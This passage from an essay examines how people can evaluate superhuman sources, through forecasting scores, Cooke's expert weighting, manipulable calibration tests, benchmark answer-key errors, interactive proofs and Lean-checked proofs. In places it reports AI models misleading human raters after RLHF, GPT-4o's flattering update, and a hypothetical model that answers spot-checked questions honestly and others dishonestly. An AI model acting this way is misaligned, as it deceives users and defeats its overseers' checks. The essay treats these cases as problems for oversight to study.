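Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these patterns. Next they studied positions alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and then they tried a new set. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the final set than in the first, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is encouraging, but the study was very small. Each grandmaster saw only about a dozen positions at each stage, so the smallest gain is roughly one more position solved. Without a comparison group, we can't know how much they would have improved through practice alone. The researchers had also discarded any pattern that a weaker program could not learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's chess is impossible to teach.

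In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a modern program to rate 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, much as Regan and Haworth did for chess. The quality of human play had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo appeared. Professionals also played more new moves, and the new moves were better than before.

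In both games, people had good reason to adopt the program's taste because they knew that it won. If a superhuman source in law or philosophy taught people to appreciate its arguments, they might become more sophisticated judges or only come to share its mistakes. They would feel equally confident either way. A consistency test would not show which had happened, because Judge C could have learned his preferences from an excellent teacher or a terrible one.

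### Sources trained to please

Some AI systems are trained on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This works well as long as people prefer good answers, but when they cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, the training rewards both.

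In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model convinced people more often but was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The model had learned to invent evidence or pick only what supported its answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried on them.

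The result now looks less secure. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reviewers of the paper's code reported bugs that made the training unrealistic. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The models were also small and are now long out of date.

Better evidence has since emerged that training on approval can go wrong in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and a trial with users, neither of which revealed the problem. Some expert testers, the connoisseurs in this case, had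 rightly said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they could not point to a test that it failed, and OpenAI released it anyway.

### How much of taste fits into words

Developers now rely heavily on written standards and automatic checks to train their models, so it matters how much of a connoisseur's judgement these can capture. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure it. They collected 2.8 million texts, including stories, jokes, news articles, patents, computer code and academic papers, and 317 million judgements that people had made of them in the ordinary course of things, such as votes, prizes and acceptances. They split each preference into four parts:

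$$P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + \epsilon(X)$$

V is what a program can check, such as whether an experiment can be reproduced. A is what a language model can judge from written criteria, such as whether a paper compares its method with the right alternatives. T is the rest of what people's preferences have in common, which might include elegant presentation. ε is noise and personal taste.

To estimate the parts, Spangher and colleagues trained one model on the results of the programs and another on those results plus scores against the written criteria. A third, the full model, also read the texts themselves and learned directly from people's verdicts. They measured how often each model ranked a preferred text above one that was not preferred, where guessing would give 0.5. For stories that Reddit users had voted on, the model with written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The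 written criteria therefore captured

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

of what the full model could predict. In academic peer review they captured 64 per cent for prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. Jokes turned out to be easier to explain, at about 85 per cent for votes on Reddit. In mathematics and programming, where people often assume that a program can check everything that matters, the criteria still missed up to 26 and 28 per cent.

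More criteria, better wording and stronger language models as judges did not close these gaps. The researchers also tried to remove misleading clues, such as a paper's topic or year of publication. They claim to have ruled out several other explanations, but not to have proved that what remains is tacit knowledge. The gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in a judgement, which fits Collins's view that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one person.

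What the criteria miss affects which work a judge would choose. When the full model and the criteria model disagreed about which of a group of papers would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. The researchers then had language models write new answers and stories, and used each of the two models to select the best. On average, the criteria model ranked the full model's top choices higher than the full model ranked the criteria model's. This suggests that training an AI system on written criteria could lose qualities that people value but cannot describe. But the researchers did not ask people which of the new texts they preferred, and they did not train a system on the criteria.

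A model that learns directly from human verdicts can evidently pick up some of a connoisseur's taste, and it would not tire as a wine taster does. But human verdicts can differ from the truth. On a mathematics forum, automatic checks of correctness hardly predicted which answers people accepted, while criteria such as a clear argument without jumps predicted this noticeably better. There is also no reason to expect such a model to recognise work too good for its human teachers to appreciate. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves, which learned from a huge number of games by strong players, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in ten thousand.

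## Track records and answer keys: judging by results

Results let a judge assess a source without following its reasoning. AlphaGo's move 37 baffled professional Go players, but nobody had to understand it to see that AlphaGo won the game. A patient who knows no surgery can still learn something about a surgeon's skill from how many of the surgeon's past patients recovered and how ill they were beforehand. The online essay *Evaluating expertise* calls this a black-box model of the expert.

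The judge still has to find out the right answers. She can get them from an answer key written by people who already know them, or she can ask about something that hasn't happened yet and wait to see what happens.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually give probabilities, so a fair score has to take account of how confident they were. The most common one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each event, the judge takes the difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. She squares the differences and averages them:

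$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose there are ten events, of which eight happen. A cautious forecaster gives each a probability of 80 per cent. He is off by 0.2 on the eight that happen and by 0.8 on the other two, so his average squared error is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10, or 0.16. A bolder forecaster says 95 per cent for the eight that happen and 5 per cent for the two that don't. She is off by 0.05 every time, so her average squared error is 0.0025. A judge can see that she did far better without knowing how she made her forecasts.

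Ten events are not many, though. There are 45 ways to choose two events out of ten, so someone who guessed at random which two would not happen has a 1 in 45 chance of getting the same excellent score. If a few hundred people guess, several will get that score by luck and look brilliant.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is q but says p, her expected score is

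$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when p equals q. The last term does not depend on what she says. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event that is 99 per cent certain, so scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. It also limits what results can reveal about a superhuman source, which would do no better than anyone else at predicting a fair coin.

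### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

An official who needs to know how likely a volcano is to erupt, or a reactor to fail, often has no track record to judge the experts by and cannot wait for one. The risk analyst Roger Cooke designed a method for such cases, which he calls the classical model. The analyst asks each expert the official's questions, along with others from the same field whose answers the analyst already knows or soon will. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts who did well on those other questions.

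Typically, the experts give a range for each quantity, with a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below it and the same chance that it is above. Over 20 questions, about 18 of the true values should fall inside the ranges. The model scores an expert's statistical accuracy as the probability of a mismatch at least as large as his if his ranges were right. If five true values fall below his ranges, five above and ten inside, with half of those ten on each side of his middle estimates, the probability is about 1 in 7,000. Narrower ranges also score higher, because anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ones, such as one metre to ten kilometres for the width of a river. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts below a chosen level of accuracy get no weight.

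Most experts in 33 professional studies carried out after 2006 had poor accuracy scores. 227 of the 320 experts scored below 0.05, the level at which statisticians normally reject a hypothesis, and about a third scored below 0.0001. But 25 of the 33 studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score.

Cooke's weighted combination of opinions scored best in 26 of the 33 studies, while equal weighting scored best in three. This comparison favours Cooke's method, because researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. When they set the weights on some questions and tested them on the rest, the weighted combination still beat equal weighting.

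Other ways of choosing experts did worse. Weighting them by how often other researchers cited their work was about as good as weighting them equally. In the few studies that asked experts to rate one another, the rankings correlated negatively with actual performance. These sparse data count somewhat against the idea that scientists' social knowledge of their colleagues should be the best kind of social judgement.

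The questions with known answers must come from the expert's own field. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs reported in *Calibration and Information in Expert Resolution* (1988) that experienced and inexperienced experts did about equally well on questions outside their field, but the experienced ones did much better on questions within it. Experts' scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict their scores in their own field.

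### Passing a test without knowing anything

Cooke's method assumes that experts say what they believe. An expert who only wants to look well informed might do something else.

Calibration is a popular test of forecasters. It should rain on about 80 per cent of the days when a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure he uses. Someone who knew the true probabilities would pass in the long run, but other people can pass too. The cautious forecaster with the ten events was perfectly calibrated, although he couldn't tell one event from another. If it rains every second day, a man who always says 50 per cent is also perfectly calibrated. His Brier score is 0.25, while anyone who noticed the pattern could score 0.

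In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved the stronger result that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass the calibration test whatever the weather does. Foster later published a simple method. The forecaster uses only round figures, such as 0, 10 and 20 per cent, and keeps a record for each one. Suppose it rained on 36 of the 100 days when he said 30 per cent, six too many, and on 37 of the 100 days when he said 40 per cent, three too few. Today he rolls a die, and says 30 per cent with probability one third and 40 per cent with probability two thirds. Rain would make his record at 30 per cent worse and his record at 40 per cent better, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these odds, the two effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains.

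Unless one of his records is already exact, he can always find two neighbouring figures like these, because it can't rain too rarely on his 0 per cent days or too often on his 100 per cent days. In the long run, his records are accurate to within roughly the gap between the figures, which he can make as small as he likes. He needs the die because, if he followed a fixed rule, it could in principle rain whenever he said less than 50 per cent and stay dry otherwise, and his records would then be badly wrong.

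The obvious remedy is a better test, but Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a very large class of tests has the same weakness. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, explain the problem through a tester, Alice, and an expert, Bob, who claims to know the probabilities that govern a series of outcomes. The result holds under these conditions:

- Alice assumes nothing about the process that produces the outcomes.
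- If Bob announces the true probabilities, he is very likely to pass, whatever they are.
- The verdict depends only on the forecasts that Bob made along the way and on what happened.
- Bob is the only expert, knows the test in advance and can choose his forecasts at random.

Under these conditions, a Bob who knows nothing can also be very likely to pass, whatever happens. The idea of the proof comes from game theory:

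1. Imagine a game in which Nature chooses the process, Bob chooses a theory of it, and Bob wins if he passes.
2. If Bob saw Nature's choice first, he could announce it and, by the second condition, pass with a probability of, say, 95 per cent.
3. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and both can randomise, a player normally does just as well by choosing first as by choosing second. This is the minmax theorem.
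4. Bob therefore has some random way of choosing a theory that passes about 95 per cent of the time against everything that Nature can do, and he can use it before he has seen any data.

The second condition is important. A rule that failed everyone with a Brier score above 0.1 would catch the man who always says 50 per cent. But if the outcomes were coin tosses, it would also fail an expert who knew everything about them that could be known.

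Olszewski and Sandroni show how this can lead Alice to pay an ignorant Bob. Suppose she offers him £10 for his theory and charges him £100 if it fails a test that the true theory passes 95 per cent of the time. If Bob knows the truth, he expects to make £5. If he knows nothing, he can still choose a theory at random in a way that fails only about 5 per cent of the time, so he also accepts, and Alice pays for a theory she could have generated at random herself. If ignorance made him almost certain to fail, he would refuse, and she would learn from his refusal that he knew nothing.

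Olszewski and Sandroni also extend the result to tests that examine Bob's whole theory, including what he would have forecast if things had gone differently, as long as any decision to pass him depends on a finite number of outcomes. They construct a test outside this class that almost never rejects the truth and that no random strategy can be sure of passing. For any such strategy, there are, in a technical sense, a great many sequences of outcomes on which Bob is practically certain to fail. Those sequences might still be very improbable, and Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail.

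Alice can do better by assuming something about the world. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (2012), require Bob's theory to be learnable from data, as standard statistical models are. Bob must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies. An expert who knows the process passes, and an ignorant one cannot manipulate the test. Stewart, in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2009), instead gives Alice prior beliefs about the process. She can then usually tell the two kinds of expert apart, but she rejects an informed expert in cases where she would soon have worked out the probabilities herself.

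### Two forecasters are easier to test than one

The simplest solution is to find a second expert. In *Comparative testing of experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) prove that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert. Alice needs no knowledge of the subject, and she can make the test as reliable as she likes within a fixed time.

We can judge between the two experts by comparing the probability each gave to the outcomes that occurred. Suppose Ann forecasts an 80 per cent chance of rain every day, Bob forecasts 50 per cent, and it rains on eight days out of ten. Ann gave this sequence a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, and Bob gave it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so she is ahead by a factor of about 7. If it keeps raining at this rate, she will be ahead by a factor of more than 200 million after 100 days.

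Bob's dice do not help him here. If Ann's probabilities are correct, the chance that his figure ever reaches 100 times hers is at most 1 in 100, whatever strategy he uses. He can avoid falling behind only by making nearly the same forecasts as Ann, in which case Alice loses little by listening to him.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use calibration instead, but check each expert separately for every combination of forecasts. The man who says 50 per cent when it rains every second day now fails if his rival has noticed the pattern, because it always rains on the days when he says 50 per cent and his rival says 100. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass whatever the others do, and false experts will fail except on a set of processes that is small in the same technical sense as before. Feinberg and Stewart also have a similar test for cases where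 none of the experts knows the truth. The false experts cannot all manipulate it at once, but it fails some true experts.

These results apply fairly well to a superhuman source because Alice does not need to know as much as either expert, though she does need to learn the outcomes. Comparing Ann and Bob also shows only which of them is better, and if neither knows much, the better one may still be a poor guide.

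### When the answer key fails

A clerk with an answer key can mark an exam in topology because a topologist has already judged which answers are correct. The key records human knowledge, so it is useful only for questions that some human could answer, and it contains any mistakes the topologist made.

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, has had both troubles. When Epoch added its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. Epoch released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected tier, then solved the only problem in it that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according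 to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The test thus went from nearly impossible to useless for ranking the best systems in 14 months. Judges can still compare the working of two systems at a time, and mathematicians can write harder problems as long as they can solve them or at least recognise a solution. Two sources that were better than all the mathematicians would both get full marks on any correct key the mathematicians wrote, so the key couldn't show which source was better.

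Errors in the answer key matter more as the source improves. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 per cent of questions and a weak source is wrong on 40 per cent, independently of the key. When they disagree, the source is nearly always wrong. If a strong source is wrong on only 2 per cent, the key is wrong in about 70 per cent of disagreements. A human judge is also usually wrong when she disagrees with a better source.

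SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Its answer key is a collection of automatic tests that a correct program should pass. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and in February 2026 it reported that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 tasks or 16 per cent of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model could therefore fail a task with a correct program of its own, or pass by remembering the original programmer's solution. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

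In this case, people could find the mistakes in the tests because they could read the programs and see that they were correct. If no human could understand the programs, no one could tell whether a failure came from a faulty test or a faulty program.

### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, so nobody has to write an answer key. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, which scores AI systems on their predictions of future events. The answers cannot be in a model's training data, and the organisers can keep asking harder questions as models improve.

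Earlier claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters mostly relied on tests using events that were already over. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, treats such tests as unreliable because models may already have the outcomes or find them in a search. Telling a model to forecast as if it didn't have the outcomes doesn't solve this. One experiment cited in the review found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores between models given that instruction and models that really didn't have them.

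Metaculus also compares a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of its professional forecasters on the same questions. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened, so it measures much the same thing as the comparison between Ann and Bob. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages so far:

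| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3 per cent, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Professional forecasters now use AI in their research, so the human standard is changing too.

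On 5 September 2026, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

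Winnings are harder to interpret. The Hindustan Times also reports that one developer of a forecasting AI turned $35 into $1.94 million, about 55,000 times as much, in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If people kept staking everything they had on fair bets, roughly one in 55,000 would do as well by luck, so a few hundred thousand such gamblers would include a handful of winners like him. The developer may well be skilled, but we heard about him because he won, so his winnings alone don't show it.

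### Copying the market

ForecastBench is another test on future events. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a computer generates the rest from databases, such as stock price records. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

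Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute also says its comparison becomes less reliable with time. It plans a new round with human forecasters.

A second, more serious objection is that the systems can see the market's price for each question, which is already a good forecast. An earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a forecaster would do by repeating the market price. ForecastBench's index gives 50 to someone who always says 50 per cent and 100 to someone with perfect foresight.

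| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they were shown. None was demonstrably better after he corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. A respectable score of 68 would therefore come mostly from the market price. This is harmless to someone who wants a forecast on a question that already has a market, but it matters a great deal if she takes the score as a reason to trust the system on a question without one.

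### From checkable questions to the rest

A track record supports conclusions about questions like the ones it covers. The questions that judges can check are precise and soon answered, and they tend to differ from those for which judges most need a superior source. The Metaculus Cup, for example, covers about four months. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

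People's forecasts, too, become less accurate further into the future, even when the forecasters are the best available. According to a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which the Hindustan Times describes, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Nobody has competent AI forecasts old enough to show how fast accuracy falls for machines.

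A short track record may do little to show whose long-range forecasts to believe. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats such as nuclear war and AI. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 1 per cent. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate, so the record didn't help determine which group to believe about 2100.

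The kind of question can matter as much as the date. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. The test took place about a year before the article, and newer systems may have improved. Causal questions are even harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened if the election had gone the other way. The institute's researchers are therefore trying out causal questions in a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

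The same article points out that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a famous set of open questions in mathematics) that year, which the article counts among their failures. Some experts reply that this may be a single mistake showing up in many correlated questions, but either way, the forecasters' good average over many subjects hid a weakness in one of them.

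Judging AI systems by their results requires further caution. Developers can most easily train a model on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and coding, so its results there may overstate its ability in subjects where answers can't be checked this way. If a model could predict which of its answers people would check, it could answer those carefully and the others carelessly or dishonestly, and its record would not show the difference.

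A judge can guard against this if checking is expensive but possible. She collects all the answers first, then pays to have a random sample checked. If 2 per cent of the answers are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one wrong answer, and the source cannot improve its odds by guessing which answers she will pick. But the sample cannot include answers that nobody can check.

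Success on checkable questions is most convincing as evidence for a source's uncheckable answers when the checkable results depend on those answers. No human can verify a chess engine's judgement of a difficult position, but the engine chooses its moves by such judgements, and it would not keep winning if they were usually bad. Similarly, a source that claimed to understand the economy could earn trust if its theory kept producing forecasts that beat everyone else's. Advice about what a policy will do over fifty years provides no such record unless the source can also predict what should happen in the first two years.

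## Checking a result one could not have produced

Someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. If she tries the primes in order from 2, she needs 23 divisions to reach one that divides 8051. If a source tells her that the answer is 83 and 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication. She doesn't have to know how the source found the numbers or be able to find them herself.

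Checking the factors of a large number takes far less computing than finding them, and the gap widens as the number grows. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using computing that would have kept a single processor core busy for about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second. Socrates' argument that a judge can recognise only the right answers she could have given herself therefore fails for factoring.

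### Easy to check, hard to find

Computer scientists put questions of this kind in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is fairly short evidence that a computer can check in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For example, whether a school can fit its lessons into a week without clashes is in NP, because anyone can check a finished timetable.

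AI systems have already produced mathematics that is easy to check in this way. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. After mathematicians constructed one with 428 rows in 2005, the smallest size still missing was 668. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Anthropic's Claude, announced matrices of that size and of the eleven other missing sizes below 2,000 (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). A short program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in a 668-row grid in moments.

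A month earlier, Alpöge had announced that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, polynomial maps that meet a certain condition never send two different points to the same place. Checking the counterexample requires only ordinary algebra and two points that it sends to the same place. Others verified it by computer within a day.

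Most computer scientists believe that finding an answer is harder than checking one, whatever the search method, but nobody has proved it. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI released a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow some of these searches must be, in October 2026. If the disproof is right, the searches can be faster than almost everyone thought, but they may still take far longer than the checks.

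A finished timetable proves that one is possible, but a source's claim that none is possible is harder to check. Nobody knows how to write a short proof for every such case, and the judge cannot try all the timetables herself.

### The colour-blind judge

A judge can sometimes check a result he could not have produced by asking questions. Suppose the judge is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical to him. Someone with normal colour vision tells him that one is red and the other green. The judge holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them again and asks whether he swapped them.

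If the balls really differ in colour, the sighted person gets it right every time. If they don't, she can only guess, and she has a one in two chance of being right. Her chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million. The judge still doesn't know what red looks like, but he has very good reason to believe that she can tell the balls apart. In Collins and Evans's imitation games, colour-blind people could pass in conversation as people with normal colour vision. They would fail this test, because fluent talk about colour doesn't help with it. The judge does have to keep his coin tosses secret and make sure that neither ball has a scratch.

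Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, and they call the judge the verifier and the source the prover. The verifier can toss coins but has only a reasonable amount of time. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved a famous result about how much the verifier can learn, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. It is usually written

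$$\text{IP} = \text{PSPACE}$$

IP is the class of questions for which a prover can convince a verifier of a true answer but has almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. It includes the questions of whether a timetable is impossible and whether the first player can force a win in a game that must end within a reasonable number of moves.

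The main trick is to replace a sum that is too long to add up with a single calculation. As a small example, the formula g(x, y) = x + 2xy + y has the values 0, 1, 1 and 4 for the four combinations in which x and y are each 0 or 1. These values add up to 6, but a lying source claims that the total is 8.

1. The judge asks for the total as a formula in x, with only y added up. The true formula is 4x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so it would expose the lie. The source has to invent one whose values add up to 8, such as 4x + 2.
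2. The judge picks a random number for x, say 10. The source's formula gives 42 there, while the true value is 41, so he now has to defend 42.
3. With x fixed at 10, he has to give a formula in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 42. The true formula, 21y + 10, gives 41, so he lies again and offers 22y + 10.
4. The judge picks a random number for y, say 7, and works out g(10, 7) herself. She gets 157, but the source's formula gives 164, so she has caught him.

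He escapes only if a false formula agrees with the true one at the number she picks. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if she picks from a billion numbers, his chance is at most one in a billion each time. She could have added up four values herself, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰. She would still need only 100 rounds and would work out the original formula just once. Lund and his colleagues showed how to turn logical questions into such sums. For instance, the claim that no timetable works becomes the claim that a sum with one term for each possible timetable equals 0.

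The theorem does not require an honest source or depend on any unproved conjecture. But the question must have an exact form that a computer could in principle work through, which rules out questions such as whether a war is justified. The judge must also do her own small calculations correctly and choose numbers that the source cannot predict. Finally, the source must be able to answer her. An AI system might correctly determine that no timetable works but be unable to supply the formulas, which can take far more computing than the answer did. Researchers who propose that AI systems debate each other before a human judge draw on the same body of theory.

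### What a proof assistant checks

In mathematics, the usual evidence for a claim is a proof, and a program can check a proof step by step if it is written out in full. Lean is one such program, called a proof assistant. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem statement and the proof in Lean's formal language. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that every step follows logically from the axioms and from definitions and theorems it has already checked. Someone also has to check that the proof doesn't add its own axioms or use the command "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof, but this is easy.

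A machine can check a formal proof no matter how long it is or who wrote it. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, while working with Claude. According to Liu, he released it as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. Someone reading one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to finish. But the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean. If those lines and the definitions they use are right, and a sound kernel accepts the proof, the hypothesis is true even if nobody reads the rest.

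People therefore still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Someone might try to express the irrationality of √6 as "there are no whole numbers a and b with a² = 6b²". This is false, because a and b could both be 0, but the mistake would do little harm, since Lean would accept no proof of the statement. A worse version is "if a and b have no common factor and are both divisible by 6, then a² is not equal to 6b²". This is true and easy to prove, but only because no such numbers exist, so proving it would not show that √6 is irrational.

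Experts make mistakes of this kind quite often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into formal language by hand and reviewed the results. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Another collection, with 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

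Experts can also dispute the statement. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a mathematical object. Proving this is part of one of the Millennium Problems. Five outside physicists checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

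*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, replies that OpenAI proved the wrong thing. It cites the official problem description, which excludes proofs that show a series of approximations has some limit without establishing enough about that limit. Edward Witten, who helped write the description, nevertheless called the proof a "very important milestone". Lean cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept every line of the code.

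### A correct proof of a theorem with a faulty paper

A correct formal proof may also show nothing about the written proof that came with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad argument that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0 \quad \text{whenever } x \geq -1$$

The argument relied on factoring x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because setting x to 0 in the factored form gives −1 instead of 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, a proof checker, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result.

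The same could happen to the student's proof about √6. The student believes that any number that divides a square also divides its root. This rule is false in general but holds for 6, so an AI system could prove only that case. Lean would then confirm that √6 is irrational, and the student would go on believing the rule.

Bastounis and his colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 the company released a long paper and a Lean proof that solutions can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest estimate in the Lean code uses five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Hansen still thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times,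 and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So a mathematician can rely on the Lean proof for the theorem, but not for the lemmas in the paper.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model, on problems from almost every branch of mathematics. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Much of the work, if correct, goes beyond what any mathematician has managed, so the release is a good test of how far people can check a source more capable than they are.

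| | |
|---|---|
| Problems that the model attempted | about 4,000 |
| Problems on which OpenAI published a result | 372 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42 per cent, or about 156 |
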